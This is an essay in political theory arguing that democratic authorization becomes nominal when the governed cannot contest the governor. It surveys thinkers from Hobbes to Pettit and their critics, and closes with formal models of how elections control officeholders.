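# How democratic authorization becomes nominal when the governed cannot contest the governor

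## Authorizing a government and challenging what it does

Democratic authorization is the act, usually an election or a law, by which a people gives someone the right to govern it. Authorization settles who may decide, but not whether the people can challenge a particular decision afterwards. They may be able to take the decision to a court or an appeal body, have a parliament question it, criticize it in the press, protest against it, or vote out whoever made it. Political theorists call such challenges contestation. Contestability is the degree to which people can make these challenges and can change the governor's conduct by making them. A "governor" here is anyone or anything that exercises public power over others, such as a president, a welfare agency, or possibly an AI system.

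A governor can be validly authorized even when the governed have very little power to contest what the governor does. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, wrote that formal democratic authorization "becomes nominal when the governed cannot meaningfully contest the governor's conduct". Officials may have counted the votes honestly and parliament may have followed every procedure, but if nothing the governed do afterwards can change what the governor does, they have no control over how the governor uses the right they granted. A nominal authorization, unlike a forged one, is still valid. Rost had in mind a hypothetical AI system far more capable than the people it governs, but the worry goes back at least to the eighteenth century. It opposes the view, held by Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, that people who have authorized a ruler have no ground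 left for complaint.

### Hobbes on authorship, and Pitkin's objection

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, in the last year of the English civil wars. In the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he borrowed terms from the theatre and the law. He called anyone who speaks or acts in another's name an actor. The author is the person who owns those words and deeds, and authority is the right to act that the author has given the actor. When an attorney signs a contract on a client's instructions, the contract binds the client as firmly as if the client had signed it.

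To explain how a state begins, Hobbes imagined every member of a crowd agreeing with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, and to authorize all its actions, on condition that the others do the same. The sovereign is not a party to this covenant. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes argued that the sovereign therefore cannot break it, so no misconduct releases the subjects from obedience. The covenant also binds those who voted against the sovereign, because by joining the assembly that chose him they tacitly agreed to accept the majority's decision. Since each subject is the author of everything the sovereign does, anyone who alleges an injury "complaineth of that whereof he himself is author", and nobody can injure himself. The sovereign may do wicked things, which Hobbes called iniquity, but cannot do his subjects an injustice.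 The sovereign also decides which doctrines people may teach and hears all legal disputes, so he controls the press and the courts that a subject might use to challenge him.

Hobbes went so far because he saw no peaceful way to settle whether a sovereign had broken the terms of his rule. If a subject accuses the sovereign and the sovereign denies it, nobody stands above both of them to judge, so the dispute "returns therefore to the sword again". He argued later in the book that a judge set over the sovereign would simply be a new sovereign. He blamed the civil war on the belief that King, Lords and Commons shared power, and he thought that the worst a government does to its people is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of such a war.

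Hobbes's own definitions expose a gap in the argument. He allowed that people can limit a representative's commission, in which case they own only the actions it covers. They own everything the representative does only if they grant authority "without stint". Hardly any modern election grants authority that way. Voters fill an office whose powers and term a constitution has already limited, and their votes do not settle whether the officeholder has stayed within those limits. Somebody has to be able to raise that question. As for the missing judge, courts in the United States and later across Europe have annulled acts of government for two centuries, and governments have mostly complied without civil war. A court that can strike down a statute commands no army and levies no taxes, so it hardly resembles the new sovereign that Hobbes expected.

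In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin took Hobbes as the model of an "authorization view", which defines a representative by how their power begins. On this view, anything the representative does once authorized counts as representing, however badly it turns out. A rival "accountability view" defines a representative by how their power ends, as someone who must eventually answer to the voters. Pitkin thought both views leave out what the representative does in between. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarizes her point, neither view contains a standard for how well a representative behaves. An observer can check only whether the representative holds the post legitimately, or whether constituents can punish him and find him responsive.

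Contestation happens in that neglected interval, while the governor is still in office. It lets people challenge a particular act based on their own views of what good government requires. Those views may conflict, so contestation does not supply the standard that Pitkin found lacking.

### The old complaint about elections

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau wrote that the English people "is free only during the election of members of parliament" and a slave as soon as the election is over. On its own, the line proves less than people who quote it tend to assume, because it depends on his belief that nobody can represent another's will and that a law is void unless the people ratify it in person. A free press or independent courts would not have satisfied him, and a reader who accepts representative government already disagrees with him.

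A less famous passage in the same book comes closer to describing nominal authorization. Rousseau described a ruler who bans public assemblies on the pretext of keeping order and then "takes advantage of a silence he does not allow to be broken", counting everyone who is too frightened to speak as a supporter. His example was the decemvirs of early Rome, ten magistrates whom the Romans elected for a year and kept on for a second, and who then tried to make their power permanent by forbidding the popular assemblies to meet. Rousseau's remedy was an assembly that meets at fixed times without being summoned and always votes on whether to keep the present form of government and on whether to leave it in the present hands. Citizens could then dismiss their governors on a regular schedule, but they would still have no way to correct one bad decision while keeping the government.

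Tocqueville accepted elections, but in *Democracy in America*, whose second part appeared in 1840, he feared a mild, busy central administration that would manage the small affairs of life on everyone's behalf. Its citizens would step out of their dependence "just long enough to select their master" and then sink back into it, consoled that they had chosen their own guardians. He expected that people who never manage anything for themselves would eventually choose their governments badly, though he offered little evidence for this prediction about habits. He still thought an elected central power "infinitely preferable" to the same power in the hands of someone who answers to nobody.

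Tocqueville relied mostly on a free press, courts and legal formalities, rather than the vote, for protection. He wrote that parliaments and declarations of popular sovereignty can coexist with personal servitude, but that servitude is never complete where the press is free, since a single oppressed person can use it to appeal to the whole nation. He valued courts because a judge has to hear a complaint even from the weakest person. He even defended tedious legal formalities because they slow the strong down and give the weak time to look around. Of the older writers, he is the nearest to Rost's claim, because he grants that the authorization is real and worth having and looks for the loss of control in the years between elections.

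Max Weber, the German sociologist, put the opposite case bluntly. In 1919 he tried to persuade Erich Ludendorff, the general who had directed much of Germany's war effort, to give himself up to the Allies, and the two men argued about democracy. Weber told him that in a democracy the people choose a leader whom they trust, and the chosen leader then says, "Now shut up and obey me." After that, Weber said, neither the people nor the party may interfere. Ludendorff replied that he could like such a democracy. Weber's widow Marianne, who recorded the exchange in her biography of him, included his next remark, which quotations often omit. He added that the people can sit in judgment afterwards and send the leader to the gallows if he has made mistakes. Even in this version of democracy the people can hold a leader to account afterwards, but they cannot contest his decisions while he governs.

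According to Shaw's *Max Weber on Democracy* (2008), Weber thought that political judgment comes only from long practice in wielding power, so ordinary voters are liable to respond emotionally and cannot direct a large modern state. Without political direction, unelected officials end up ruling. Weber thought a leader with a strong personal following could control the bureaucracy, and in what he called "plebiscitary leadership democracy" the voters do little more than give that leader a mandate. Shaw concludes that the arrangement preserves political power for the people without giving them any. Weber wanted the leader to be free from interference, but he did want a check on officials, and in 1918 he argued for parliamentary committees with the right to extract information from them.

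The economist Joseph Schumpeter built on Weber and reached a larger audience. His *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) defined democracy as a method for choosing rulers through competition for votes. Pettit (2025) writes in *The what, the why and the how of democracy* that political scientists of the left and the right now share this definition. Schumpeter also held that once voters have elected someone, political action is that person's business, and they should not try to instruct him, even by sending him large numbers of letters and telegrams. He argued that people who are careful in their own trade reason carelessly about national policy, because their individual opinion changes nothing and they suffer no penalty for being wrong. A government that gives way to every shift in such opinion cannot carry out a consistent policy. In his view, voters who object to a government should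 refuse to re-elect it.

Schumpeter's position is reasonable, and it conflicts with Rost's claim less than it first appears to. He also held that real competition for votes normally requires considerable freedom of discussion and of the press. His voters therefore have the means to challenge a government. Out of good sense they leave those means mostly unused, but they can use them if a government alarms them enough. People who lack those means have no such choice. The remaining disagreement is over whether the next election gives voters enough control. Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, thinks it does not, and he counts contestation through the media, the courts and street protest as a second form of control alongside selection.

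### What a challenge needs in order to work

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the standard account of what it means to hold a governor to account. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, tribunal or electorate. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This is broader than Pitkin's use of the word, because a minister can be held to account in this way halfway through a term.

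The parts can partly make up for one another. In Rost's example, a central bank may explain its reasoning poorly but still have to testify before legislators who can judge whether it met its inflation target and can replace its leadership. The power to impose consequences is harder to do without. A committee without it can hear all the evidence and condemn what it hears, but can do nothing further. Contestation also requires that the people affected have a way to raise a challenge, which must exist before the relationship Bovens describes begins. A minister may answer fully to parliament while a person harmed by the ministry has no legal standing to bring a case before anyone.

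In *Polyarchy* (1971), the American political scientist Robert Dahl showed that voting rights and open opposition can exist largely without each other. He measured regimes by participation, the share of the population that may vote and stand for office, and by contestation, how freely opponents may organize, speak and compete against the government. He applied contestation to whole regimes rather than to single decisions. Late eighteenth-century Britain had vigorous public opposition but a tiny electorate, while the Soviet Union had universal suffrage and almost no opposition. Official Soviet turnout exceeded 99 percent in the decades after the Second World War, and until the reforms of the late 1980s each ballot carried a single name that the Communist Party had approved. Voters who agreed could drop the ballot in the box unmarked, but those who wanted to strike out the name usually had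 to walk to a booth in view of the officials, which revealed their dissent.

Yet Soviet citizens wrote to newspapers and party offices in enormous numbers to complain about leaking roofs and bullying managers, and some of them got results. The same person might successfully contest a housing office's decision but have no way to contest a war. Contestability therefore varies by kind of decision, and a single score for a whole country can hide that variation.

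### Three conditions and a test

Suppose a benefits office cuts off a tenant's payments by mistake. Contestation works if a tribunal looks at the facts and restores the money before the rent falls due. It is late if the tribunal restores the money two years later, after the tenant has lost the flat, and weak if the tribunal corrects her case while the office goes on making the same mistake in others. It is nominal if the tribunal may check only whether the office filled in its own forms properly, because the tenant can then appeal as often as she likes without getting the mistake corrected.

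The European Union's "yellow card" shows that real procedures can be hard to classify. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a draft EU law deals with something better left to the member states. If their objections reach a third of the votes allotted to them, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it. In 2012 twelve parliaments passed that threshold for the first time, against a proposal on the right to strike known as Monti II, and the Commission withdrew it. The Commission attributed the withdrawal to a lack of support among the member governments and did not accept the parliaments' objections. Rost infers that the challenge succeeded only because political conditions already favoured withdrawal. On that reading, the yellow card is a weak form of contestation that happened to succeed once, and a governor's change of course after a challenge is poor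 evidence that the challenge caused it.

In most cases, whether authorization is real or nominal depends on whether a well-founded challenge by those affected could change the government's conduct in time to matter. A government that rarely loses in court can still pass this test, provided that it would lose when it was in the wrong. The challenge must be well-founded because nobody has a right to win every dispute, and a person who gets a fair hearing and loses has still contested the decision. Hearings must be open to everyone affected, not only to insiders or the well-connected. How soon a remedy must come depends on the harm. A refund can repair an overcharge years later, but a ruling against a demolition must come before the house is gone. The test covers all routes of challenge together, so a useless tribunal does not make a government's authorization nominal if newspapers can shame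 the minister into acting, or if voters can remove the government before the damage is permanent.

The governor and the challenger will usually disagree about whether a complaint is "well-founded", which is Hobbes's difficulty again. In past cases, an audit, a court ruling or the government's own later admission often establishes that certain complaints were correct, and it is then possible to check what happened to them when people first made them. The number of complaints is a much worse guide, because a governor who receives none may govern people who are contented, who have learned that complaining is useless, or who are as frightened as the subjects of Rousseau's prince.

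## The argument that consent by vote is not enough

Philip Pettit's argument against relying on elections alone starts from an old idea of freedom and reaches the state only after several steps. Some critics accept that idea but reject his conclusions about courts and tribunals, while others reject the idea itself.

### The kindly master

For the Romans, a free person was someone who, unlike a slave, did not live at another's mercy. Pettit is one of several modern thinkers, called republicans after the Roman republic, who have revived this idea. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he says that a person interferes with another by removing one of her options, penalizing it, deceiving her about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these things. Anyone who can interfere with her more or less at will dominates her, even if he never does so. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire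 a worker for talking politics but lets her talk, so that she says what she likes only with his permission.

The extreme case is a slave whose kindly master lets him travel, marry and earn money as he pleases. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, this slave would be free for as long as his master stayed kind. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019), Pettit quotes the seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney, who thought that conclusion absurd: "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world".

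Pettit is concerned with such power over the basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. He does not treat every such power as a serious wrong. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

Niko Kolodny objects in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that republicans worry about what happens in imaginary worlds when they should look at how people treat each other in this one. Pettit replies that having power over someone is a fact about the actual world. The slave's owner can have him whipped today, but a stranger who might one day buy him cannot. The stranger is only a risk, and the slave should worry about him only to the extent that the purchase is likely.

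That distinction is sound, but it does not show that uncontrolled power is what makes slavery wrong. Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is that one person ranks as another's inferior, which is also true of slavery. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". The example of the kindly master is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems, because readers may object to it for reasons unrelated to domination.

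### The state as a possible master

A state can tax, fine, imprison and evict the people who live under it, and most of them have nowhere else to go. Pettit treats the state as an agent distinct from its officials, so it may dominate people even when those officials are decent. A judge who must impose the sentence the law prescribes has no real choice and so does not dominate the prisoner, but the state that made the law may.

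Pettit's example of such a kindly master is the British Parliament of 1766. It repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the American colonists hated, and at the same time declared that it had "full power and authority" to make laws binding them. The repeal gave the colonists what they had asked for, but the declaration still enraged them. Richard Price, a Welsh minister who took their side, argued that a community under another's power is no freer than a person under a master, however fairly the master behaves.

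Pettit argues that consenting to enter a relationship gives nobody control over what happens inside it. This is his reply to Hobbes, who would have said that subjects have no complaint because they authorized their ruler. In classical Rome, a foreigner could make himself a slave by contract, perhaps to live in the city, and his master could then do what he liked with him. A right to leave a country would not help much, since no other country has to take in those who go, and every country available might be equally domineering. Majority rule leaves out whoever loses the vote. People who have lost to a self-interested faction have good reason to doubt Rousseau's view that citizens in the minority are mistaken about what they themselves, as members of the community, really want.

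Pettit also rejects government by the wise and good. Daniel Bell's *The China Model* (2015) defends choosing rulers for their ability and virtue, based on an idealized version of Chinese practice. Pettit argues that even if this selection worked, virtuous people can weaken or become corrupt, and their subjects would depend on their staying virtuous. He briefly considers a state run by a robot with no will of its own, but doubts that it could keep the law up to date as people's interests changed. Even if it could, citizens would need some way to decide whether to keep the robot, or later generations would live under the will of whoever had installed it.

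The remaining option is control by the governed. Pettit illustrates it with a woman who spends too much on weekend trips abroad, so she gives a friend her passport and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. When she asks for it on a Friday and he refuses, he interferes with her, but he does not dominate her because he is following her terms. A state could likewise interfere with its citizens without dominating them if they set the terms.

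Pettit admits that the comparison is loose. The woman chose her friend and wrote the rules alone, whereas nobody chose to be born under a state, and millions of people must share in making its rules. Pettit answers that people live under states and among neighbours because of history, so nobody dominated them by putting them there, and that anyone who wanted more than an equal share of control would be trying to dominate the rest. He concludes that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling it. An equal share gives each citizen much less control than the woman has, since any one citizen may dislike nearly everything that results.

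### Authors and editors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, explains this control with an analogy to newspapers. The people act as authors when they elect governments. Parties that compete for votes have a reason to look for policies the public would support, so elections reduce the danger that a government will overlook a good policy. People act as editors when they challenge what the government has produced and try to have it changed or withdrawn. They need to do so because an elected government may adopt a policy that serves only part of the public. A majority may vote for its own interests at a minority's expense, or insiders with money, office or connections may shape policy to serve themselves without voters seeing it.

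The Ulster Unionist Party, supported by Northern Ireland's Protestant majority, won all twelve elections to the regional parliament at Stormont between 1921 and 1969. Catholics made up about a third of the population, and in that time their representatives got only one bill of their own through parliament, a 1931 act to protect wild birds. In 1969 an official commission under the Scottish judge Lord Cameron found good grounds for Catholic complaints about public housing, council jobs and ward boundaries in several districts. The rules for council elections were also unfair, but fairer rules would not have given Catholics a majority at Stormont, so their votes still would not have changed who governed.

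An editor can influence a newspaper without changing an article. Writers who know she may cut a paragraph often leave it out, and when she lets an article through, she shares responsibility for it. Pettit thinks citizens control a government in the same ways. A minister who expects to lose in court may drop a plan before anyone sues, and a policy that people could challenge but don't stays in place partly because they allow it. This control is hard to observe from outside because it produces few lawsuits or protests.

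In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit sets out three conditions for people to challenge government decisions effectively. The government must base its decisions on stated reasons, because nobody can argue against a bare bargain or an order. Every group that a decision may affect must have a way to object. Finally, a forum must hear complaints and settle them in a way that the complainants can accept as fair even when they lose. Pettit's 2002 paper cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues that makes this last condition seem more achievable. They found that people's willingness to accept a ruling depends more on whether they regard the process as impartial than on whether they like the result.

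Pettit opposes government by constant referendum because of the requirement of stated grounds. He uses a logical example, illustrated by the following three voters, each of whom is consistent.

| | Should pensions rise? | If pensions rise, must taxes rise? | Should taxes rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

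Suppose the majority wants higher pensions, believes that they require higher taxes, and rejects higher taxes. A pensioner or taxpayer who wanted to challenge the result would find no coherent reasoning behind it. A legislature can notice the contradiction and vote again, but millions of separate voters cannot. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that no procedure that treats all voters and all questions even-handedly can rule out such contradictions for every possible set of opinions. This is a good argument for representatives who must explain themselves, but not against an occasional referendum on a single, self-contained question.

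### Control that survives the governor's bad mood

Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) sets a more demanding standard by requiring popular control to be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious. Control is individualized if each citizen has an equal share in it and it pushes government in a direction that everyone who accepts equal terms with others can live with. It is unconditioned if it does not depend on the goodwill of the government or a third party, such as an army that tolerates elections for now. A president who listens to her critics out of courtesy fails this condition for the same reason the kindly master does. Pettit thinks control becomes unconditioned when people are ready to resist a government that ignores them and the government knows it.

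Control is efficacious if it is strong enough to pass what Pettit calls the tough-luck test. If the state decides to build a prison next to a family's house, a good enough system of control gives the family reason to regard the choice of site as bad luck, like a natural accident, and no reason to suspect that the authorities were hostile or indifferent to people like them. The family's actual beliefs do not settle whether the state passes the test. Pettit adds that the state may pass even if some official did dislike the neighbourhood, provided that the system, working properly, would have chosen the same site.

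This test is hard to apply because nobody can rerun the decision with kinder officials. An investigator could check whether the planners published their reasons, applied the same criteria to richer districts, and ever moved a prison after similar objections. Those checks would catch crude discrimination but miss a bias built into the criteria by the planners. In his 2019 chapter, Pettit calls his theory a regulative ideal, which existing democracies satisfy only in part.

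Thomas Simpson, and Kolodny after him, think the ideal is self-defeating, because a people strong enough to control the state is also strong enough to oppress any one citizen, and no higher power can prevent it. Hobbes raised much the same objection to setting a judge over the sovereign. Pettit answers that the people can act together only in ways that existing rules and institutions plan for. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. Likewise, citizens have procedures for voting a government out or taking it to court, but none for jointly oppressing one neighbour.

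The answer works for the people as a whole, but a majority party has leaders, meetings and a programme, and can plan whatever it likes. The minority in Northern Ireland had to fear such a party. Pettit's theory therefore depends heavily on whether courts, tribunals and protest can protect people against an organized majority, and several critics doubt that they can or should.

### Vetoes, experts and parliaments

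Ian Shapiro agrees with Pettit that domination is the evil to fight. But according to Sager's (2016) review of Shapiro's *Politics against Domination*, Shapiro thinks separated powers, judicial review and supermajority rules make it worse. Each body that can block a law gives people with money and lawyers another place to stop it, so these devices entrench the status quo. Judges do not reliably protect minorities either, because they usually share the values of dominant groups. American history offers much support for his view. For example, the Supreme Court struck down two federal laws against child labour, in 1918 and 1922. Shapiro would rather rely on parties competing for a majority and governments that fear losing the next election.

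In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit (2024) replies by conceding that the United States suffers from gridlock and lobbying, which he blames on a system where a lobby can sometimes kill a bill by winning over a few legislators, or even one. In Australia, members of the governing party must back the prime minister or risk bringing the government down, so a lobby has to persuade a minister or a whole party, often in public view. Yet Australia has independent courts, auditors, an ombudsman and an appeals tribunal. Pettit calls this explanation tentative and says it needs empirical checking, and a comparison of two countries can hardly support a firmer conclusion.

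A better reply to Shapiro's objection is that an appeal is not a veto. A tribunal that orders a council to rehouse a family leaves the council's housing policy in place, and it should reject a bad complaint. The objection is strong against adding more bodies that can stop legislation, but much weaker against giving people a hearing about what officials have done to them. It still has some force there, because a hearing that costs more than most people can pay will mainly serve the rich. Shapiro's own remedy, electoral competition, also has a gap when a government has little reason to fear the next election, as with the Unionist government at Stormont.

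John McCormick, a political theorist who works on Machiavelli, complains in *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) that Pettit hands the editing to judges, commissioners and other professionals, so that an elite decides the grievances ordinary people raise. Pettit's *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) shows why he is worried. It proposes that parliament appoint a commission of experts and members of the public to set sentencing guidelines, and suggests similar bodies for questions such as prostitution. Pettit argues that politicians cannot resist exploiting horrific crimes, and gives the American presidential campaign of 1988 as an example. Michael Dukakis governed a state with comparatively good crime figures and light sentences, but he lost the initiative when George Bush publicized a crime that a prisoner, Willie Horton, had committed while on leave under a state programme.

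McCormick prefers to revive the Roman tribunes, whom the common people elected to protect them against magistrates. In his version, a lottery would pick fifty-one Americans each year, excluding the wealthy and the politically powerful. They could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision by majority vote. White (2014) shares his concern and holds that a republican democracy needs robust institutions to guard against oligarchy.

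In a lecture handout, Pettit (2024) acknowledged that checks on elected government can look like "sidelining the people in favor of an elite". He would keep his commissions under parliament's ultimate control. For questions such as where to put an airport, he would have about three hundred randomly chosen citizens study the issue before giving their opinions.

This reply is only half convincing. A commission that writes sentencing policy is making decisions, and citizens who used to influence those decisions by voting have gained no new way to challenge them. McCormick is right about such bodies, but those that apply agreed rules to individual cases are easier to defend. When an appointed Housing Executive took over public housing from Northern Ireland's elected councils in 1971, Catholic families had good reason to welcome the change. In any case, McCormick disagrees with Pettit about who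 should sit in the forum, and his tribunes would give ordinary people more power to contest decisions than Pettit does.

Richard Bellamy uses Pettit's idea of freedom to defend parliament. In *Political Constitutionalism* (2007), he argues that equal votes and competition between parties already force politicians to hear the other side, since a party has to win over people who disagree with it. A judge who overrules parliament puts one person's opinion above those of millions of equals, which looks to Bellamy like domination. Jeremy Waldron reaches a similar conclusion in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He argues that people disagree in good faith about what rights require, and so do judges. Because judges settle their disagreements by majority vote, sometimes five to four, moving the question to a court only changes whose majority counts.

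Waldron's argument is hard to answer within the limits he sets for it. He assumes a society with working democratic institutions and a general commitment to individual and minority rights, and he allows that the case may differ where a majority is prejudiced against a minority. His argument also applies only to courts that strike down legislation, not to courts that review what officials do. A claimant who says that an agency has misapplied the law is asking a court to enforce parliament's decision, so even a strict supporter of parliamentary supremacy can want her to have a hearing. Pettit can reply to Bellamy that party competition protects only those whose votes some party needs.

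Adam Przeworski, a political scientist, expects less of elections than either of them. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy: A Defense* (1999), he grants that elections do not reliably make governments wise, representative or accountable. He values them because they let people change rulers without bloodshed. Losers who may win next time have a reason to wait, and the count shows everyone roughly how many people would be on each side in a fight. He thinks the mere prospect of taking turns could keep the peace even if a coin toss picked the winner.

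This is a serious achievement, and Pettit also wants elections. But the peace depends on the losers expecting a turn in power, and Northern Ireland's Catholics could not expect one at Stormont. Regular elections there did not prevent three decades of violence, though the dispute over whether Northern Ireland should exist at all was also a major cause. Przeworski's argument is also about removing rulers, with little on how to correct one of their decisions, so someone can accept all of it and still think that a wrongly evicted family needs a tribunal.

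### If only results matter

Richard Arneson rejects the starting point in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004). He argues that a vote is a small share of power over other people, and that nobody has a right to such power for its own sake. People should have whichever political system best protects everyone's rights and interests in the long run, a position philosophers call instrumentalism. An instrumentalist can object to the kindly master because masters rarely stay kind. But on this view, if a ruler would govern better than any democracy, and go on doing so, the subjects would have no complaint about lacking control. Some people now reason in the same way about highly capable AI systems.

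Jason Brennan uses this view to argue against universal suffrage. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he imagines a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, or out of dislike for him. Brennan thinks that nobody should have to submit to such a verdict, and that an ignorant electorate treats the governed the same way. He suggests trying epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, for example by requiring voters to pass a test of basic political knowledge, giving better-informed citizens extra votes, or letting a council of qualified citizens veto bad laws.

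Brennan would keep free political speech and constitutional rights, so he weakens the people's power to authorize government much more than their power to contest it. A citizen who failed the test could still sue, publish and protest, but those in power might not listen. A minister fears a newspaper partly because its readers vote, and could more safely ignore a protest by people without a vote.

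Thomas Christiano answers instrumentalism without relying on non-domination. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that justice requires institutions to treat people as equals in a way they can see. Everyone's judgment is fallible and leans towards their own interests and experience, so a group that rules alone will tend to mistake its own good for the common good, even when it means well. The people it excludes can see that it has discounted their judgment. People can recognize an equal say as equal treatment even while they disagree about everything else. Christiano also thinks that democratic authority weakens when a minority loses on nearly every issue, so his argument gives some support to protections beyond the vote. Arneson can reply that visible equality is worth little to people if it brings them worse schools and more wars. Which of them is right depends partly on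 how much the results would differ.

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing more than others does not give someone the right to rule them. He answers the expert who claims that right, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a patient should eat and still have no right to force-feed him. Estlund holds that authority over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view among them, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. He adds that any test for voters may favour social groups with shared biases that nobody has noticed, and those biases could do more harm than the voters' knowledge does good.

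Brennan's reply to the first point is that he does not claim that knowledge gives anyone the right to rule, only that incompetence takes it away, as with the jury. This does not answer Estlund's worry about hidden bias, since somebody still has to write the test and decide who passes. But that worry is partly about results, and a sufficiently well-tested epistocracy might overcome it. Estlund himself defends democracy partly because he thinks it tends to make better decisions than a random choice would.

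### What depends on non-domination

Pettit would hold that people living under a governor who always decided well, and would go on doing so, were still unfree unless they could control what was done to them. That conclusion depends on accepting non-domination, and a reader who thinks a kindly master's slave is merely lucky, and might not stay lucky, has no reason to accept it. Kolodny's concern about inferiority is similar but covers fewer cases. He thinks only a person can rank above another person, so an institution could not wrong anyone in this way unless people were behind its decisions.

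None of these objections defeats the more modest claim that people harmed by a government's decision need a hearing. Governments make mistakes and favour their friends, the people who suffer are often the first to know, and a vote that covers hundreds of issues at once cannot correct a single decision. Shapiro, Waldron and Arneson could all accept this claim, though Arneson would do so only as long as hearings improved results. Christiano gives a firmer reason for it, which would hold even under a fairly competent government, but he gives more support to an equal vote and an effective parliament than to appointed judges.

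None of these arguments shows that courts should be able to strike down legislation. The case for that power depends on how well a country's parliament works and whether the same people always lose there. It was much stronger in Northern Ireland in 1960 than it would be in a country where the governing party regularly changes.

The claim that authorization becomes nominal when nobody can contest the governor describes who has control. It does not depend on the ideal of non-domination, and people can accept it without objecting to the result. Hobbes, for example, would have agreed that subjects have no control over their sovereign, and he recommended that arrangement.

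## What a vote can and cannot make a governor do

In Hobbes's theory, subjects have no power over a sovereign they have authorized, but voters have some power over their governors because most governors want to be re-elected. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have modelled mathematically how much good behaviour voters can get by offering another term. In these models, elections restrain governors but do not prevent all misconduct, even when voters are rational and votes are counted honestly.

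### The price of another term

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) imagines an officeholder with ordinary tastes who uses the office for his own benefit. He overpays government contractors and gets part of the money back as campaign contributions, business for his law firm or the promise of a job. The voters all want the same level of public spending and can see what he spends. They cannot write the budget, but they can set a ceiling and refuse to re-elect him if he exceeds it.

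The officeholder can take as much as possible now and lose the election, or take less and stay. Let M be the most he could take each year, T the amount he can take under the voters' ceiling, s his salary, w what he would earn outside politics, and d the present value of one unit of money that arrives a term later. Holding back costs him M − T in this term. Losing the election would cost him M + s − w in the next, which is worth d times as much today. He holds back only if the first cost is no greater than the second, so voters must let him take at least

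T = (1 − d) × M + d × (w − s).

Suppose M is 100, his salary equals his outside pay, terms last four years, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Then d is about 0.82 and T is about 18. If voters set a stricter ceiling, he would take the full 100 and leave. With eight-year terms, the threat of losing is further off, so T rises to 33. If terms stay at four years but voters pay him 10 more than he could earn elsewhere, T falls to about 10. Barro concluded that the public will generally want to pay politicians more than the minimum needed to attract them.

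None of this works on an officeholder who is about to retire, since he has no next term to lose. Barro suggested that parties might restrain him instead by rewarding well-behaved former officeholders with appointments.

In Barro's model, voters know everything they need to know about the budget. In Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986), voters see how well off they are, but not how hard the governor worked. Results also depend on conditions, such as the state of the world economy, that the governor observes and voters do not. Voters therefore follow a simple rule of re-electing the governor only if the result reaches a certain standard.

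Suppose the result is the governor's effort multiplied by conditions, which are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the governor values another term at 0.8 units of effort. Voters can then choose among the following standards.

| Standard the voters set | How often the governor tries to meet it | Average result for voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% of terms | 0.15 |
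| 0.4 | 50% of terms | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 25% of terms | 0.15 |

A lenient standard lets the governor get by with little effort, while a harsh one makes him give up more often. Even under the best of the three, 0.4, he needs only 0.4 units of effort in perfect conditions, half of what another term is worth to him. When conditions are worse than 0.5, he does nothing, and the voters replace him with someone who would have done the same. If voters could observe the conditions, they could demand 0.8 units of effort every time and would get 0.4 on average, twice what they get under the 0.4 standard. Ferejohn concludes more generally that officials can take more for themselves the more they know that voters do not.

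*Incumbent performance and electoral control: a comment* (Gieczewski and Li, 2023) corrected a mistake in Ferejohn's solution. Voters get more effort from a governor early on if they start with a demanding standard and gradually relax it, rather than keeping the same standard in every term, as Ferejohn thought they should. The correction does not solve the problem of private information.

Ferejohn also found that voters have less control when a defeated party can expect to return to power soon, as in a two-party system, because the party then has less to lose from defeat. This is in tension with Przeworski's defence of elections, since the same expectation of another turn in power that keeps losers peaceful also weakens the threat of defeat.

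### Playing voters off against one another

Ferejohn's model gives a much bleaker result when voters, instead of all wanting the same thing, each care only about their own share of what the government provides. Suppose three districts of equal size each demand a new hospital in return for their votes. The governor needs only two of them to win re-election, so the district that expects to be left out lowers its demand to a clinic, since a clinic is better than nothing. One of the other two then has reason to ask for even less. The districts keep undercutting one another until they all ask for nothing, and the governor wins re-election without providing anything.

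No real electorate behaves quite like this, because governors can rarely direct benefits so precisely and voters have loyalties they will not trade away. But the mechanism is familiar. A governor who needs only a majority can ignore everyone outside it, as the Unionist government at Stormont largely did, and can make the people inside it compete for favours.

Voters can keep the governor from playing them against each other by judging the government on how the whole country is doing. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting, and Ferejohn cited evidence that it is common. If everyone votes this way, the governor gains nothing by dividing them, and voters regain as much control as they have in the simpler model. But someone has to get millions of people to agree on a measure of national performance, and politicians will tempt groups to abandon it.

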